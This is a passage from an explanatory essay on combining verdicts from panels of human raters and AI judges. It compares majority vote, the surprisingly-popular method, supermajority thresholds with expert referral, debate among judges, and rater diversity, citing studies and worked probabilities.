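Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48 percent, and much smaller for general knowledge, at 14 percent.

The method was tested on questions that the majority often got wrong. Every question about capitals named the state's most populous city, which makes it easy to err in the same way as people who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. The majority would presumably be wrong less often in a typical contract review, so the method would improve accuracy less.

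Predicting future events is harder, because the missing information may not exist yet. Lee, Danileiko and Vi first reported that the method beat the majority at predicting American football games. They then found a coding error and published *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, which lowers the method's correct predictions from 174 to 170 out of 256, slightly fewer than the majority vote of the same participants got right. In one game, 22 percent of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, but the group had expected only 20 percent to do so. The method therefore chose the Browns, who lost.

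Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies for *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Forecasts | Raters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
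| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 election races | Best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly basketball fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the method works best with people who know the subject. That fits the theory, which requires someone to have the information that others lack. But the evidence is weak, because the advantage among those who scored highest on football knowledge was only two and a half games, with ties counting as half. The results for self-described experts also suggest that a developer should test raters' knowledge instead of asking them how much they know.

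### Supermajorities and referral to experts

A developer can also use the size of the majority. For example, a rule might accept a panel's verdict if at least seven of nine raters agree and otherwise pass the question to an expert. This costs more only on contested questions, and it suits ambiguous passages. The table shows how the rule performs when raters decide separately.

| Share of raters who get the question wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Referred to an expert | Wrong verdict accepted |
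|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 60% | 73% | 74% | 23% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 5% | 95% |

The rule helps a great deal when 60 percent of raters are wrong but hardly at all when 90 percent are, because the panel then agrees as strongly as it does on an easy question. Requiring all nine raters to agree would still accept the wrong verdict on 39 percent of the questions that 90 percent of raters get wrong, and would send 61 percent of the easy questions to an expert.

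In a simulation by Prelec and colleagues, majorities of 90 percent were right about 90 percent of the time, but majorities of 55 percent were right little more than half the time. Small samples did not cause these errors. Condorcet's theorem would make a 55 percent majority in a large crowd almost certainly right, but it assumes that the correct answer is always the more popular one.

A developer might require unanimous approval for clauses that could do serious harm. Bradley and Thompson recommend unanimity when accepting a false claim would be disastrous, although requiring it also leads to rejecting most true claims. If nine independent raters each miss a fault 10 percent of the time, all nine miss it only once in a billion cases, but they can still all miss a fault that fits a common misconception.

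Unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than approval with one dissenter. Suppose each rater approves a sound clause 85 percent of the time and an ordinary faulty clause 15 percent of the time, but one faulty clause in five reads so much like standard wording that every rater approves it. All nine raters then approve 23 percent of sound clauses and 20 percent of faulty ones, so unanimous approval is very weak evidence that a clause is sound. Exactly eight raters approve 37 percent of sound clauses but almost no faulty ones. Li and Hai show that this can happen in their model when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

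They also measured how much a better threshold helps panels of AI judges. They scored each panel by a loss that weights wrong approvals and wrong rejections by how serious each is. The average loss was 60.3 with a simple majority. It fell to 52.5 when they chose the threshold using these weights and assumed independent errors, and to 50.8 when they used measured correlations instead of assuming independence. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking into account which mistake was more serious.

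A developer who sends only split verdicts to experts won't learn how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. It would help to send them a random sample of unanimous verdicts too. If 5 percent of unanimous verdicts are wrong, checking 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error, if the experts don't make the same errors.

### Discussion among raters

All these methods choose among the answers raters gave, so they fail if nobody gave the right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured this for three AI models that each answered 150 questions 16 times. When the majority answer was wrong, the correct one appeared among the 16 responses only 43 percent of the time. Yes-or-no questions have fewer possible answers, but a small panel may still include nobody who knows the right one.

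Discussion can produce new answers and spread what one person knows. A panel of nine people from Kim's surveys has a 61 percent chance of including someone who knows the law on firing an employee out of dislike and could tell the others. If that person always convinced them, discussion would give the right answer 61 percent of the time, while a majority vote would almost never be right. But the other eight might instead talk that person out of the correct answer.

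In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested discussion among AI judges. The judges first answered separately, then read one another's responses and revised their own until they all agreed or reached a round limit. On LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges, discussion beat a majority vote for all four models tested. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 77.8 percent with a majority vote to 81.8 percent with discussion. On BIG-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, two models gained less than a point and two lost several, including Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 81.8 to 74.0 percent.

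Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion beats a majority vote if at least one judge starts from the right understanding of the question and the judges' responses are independent once that understanding is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that judges who copy one another or share strong biases may violate the independence assumption. The losses on BIG-Bench show that the guarantee can fail in practice.

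People can also copy one another. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* found that social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd's answers worse. If nine raters are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority of separate votes is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the extreme case where everyone follows the first speaker, the panel is always unanimous but wrong 30 percent of the time. As with Christiano's deliberating agents, a persuasive member can do more damage than one vote would allow.

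Collecting a private vote before the discussion and another afterwards would limit this problem. If a panel moves from 5–4 to 9–0, the nine final votes are not independent opinions, and the first vote preserves the original split. The developer can also ask panel members what changed their minds, to find out whether it was something checkable, such as a reference to a statute, or only someone's confident tone.

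### Raters with different training

Discussion tends to make raters more alike, but a developer can instead recruit raters who differ from the start. This lowers the correlation between their errors only if they differ in whatever causes the shared mistakes, such as their training or the sources they consult. Recruiting people from different states would do little to prevent the mistake about dismissal.

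A majority vote may be unreliable even among highly trained raters. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals and graduate students without art training to estimate the prices of 90 artworks. The professionals were better at telling expensive works from cheap ones, but both groups were biased towards low prices. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals priced it that high only 10 percent of the time.

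It is also uncertain whether using AI judges from different model families reduces shared errors. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than models from different families. It is safer to measure the correlations between raters' errors on questions with known answers than to infer them from the raters' backgrounds.

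Choosing a more diverse group of raters can also mean choosing less accurate ones, because the best-qualified people often have similar training. The table uses the one-factor model to compare experts who tend to make the same mistakes with a more varied group whose members are less accurate.

| Raters | Majority wrong: 90% accurate, latent correlation 0.6 | Majority wrong: 80% accurate, latent correlation 0.1 |
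|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% |
| 9 | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 0.4% |

The similar experts are clearly better with three raters, but the varied group is slightly ahead with nine. A developer who can afford only a small panel should therefore put accuracy first, even though a varied panel would have a higher effective number of raters.

A simple majority also makes poor use of a panel that mixes experts and laypeople. Suppose four employment lawyers, each right 95 percent of the time, join five people who each have a 10 percent chance of knowing the law on firing someone out of dislike. The majority is right only 35 percent of the time, because the lawyers are outnumbered. If the developer instead requires seven of the nine to agree, and refers the question to an expert when they don't, the expert is needed 98 percent of the time and the panel accepts the wrong answer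 less than 1 percent of the time. With nine people from Kim's surveys and no lawyers, the same rule would accept the wrong answer about 95 percent of the time.
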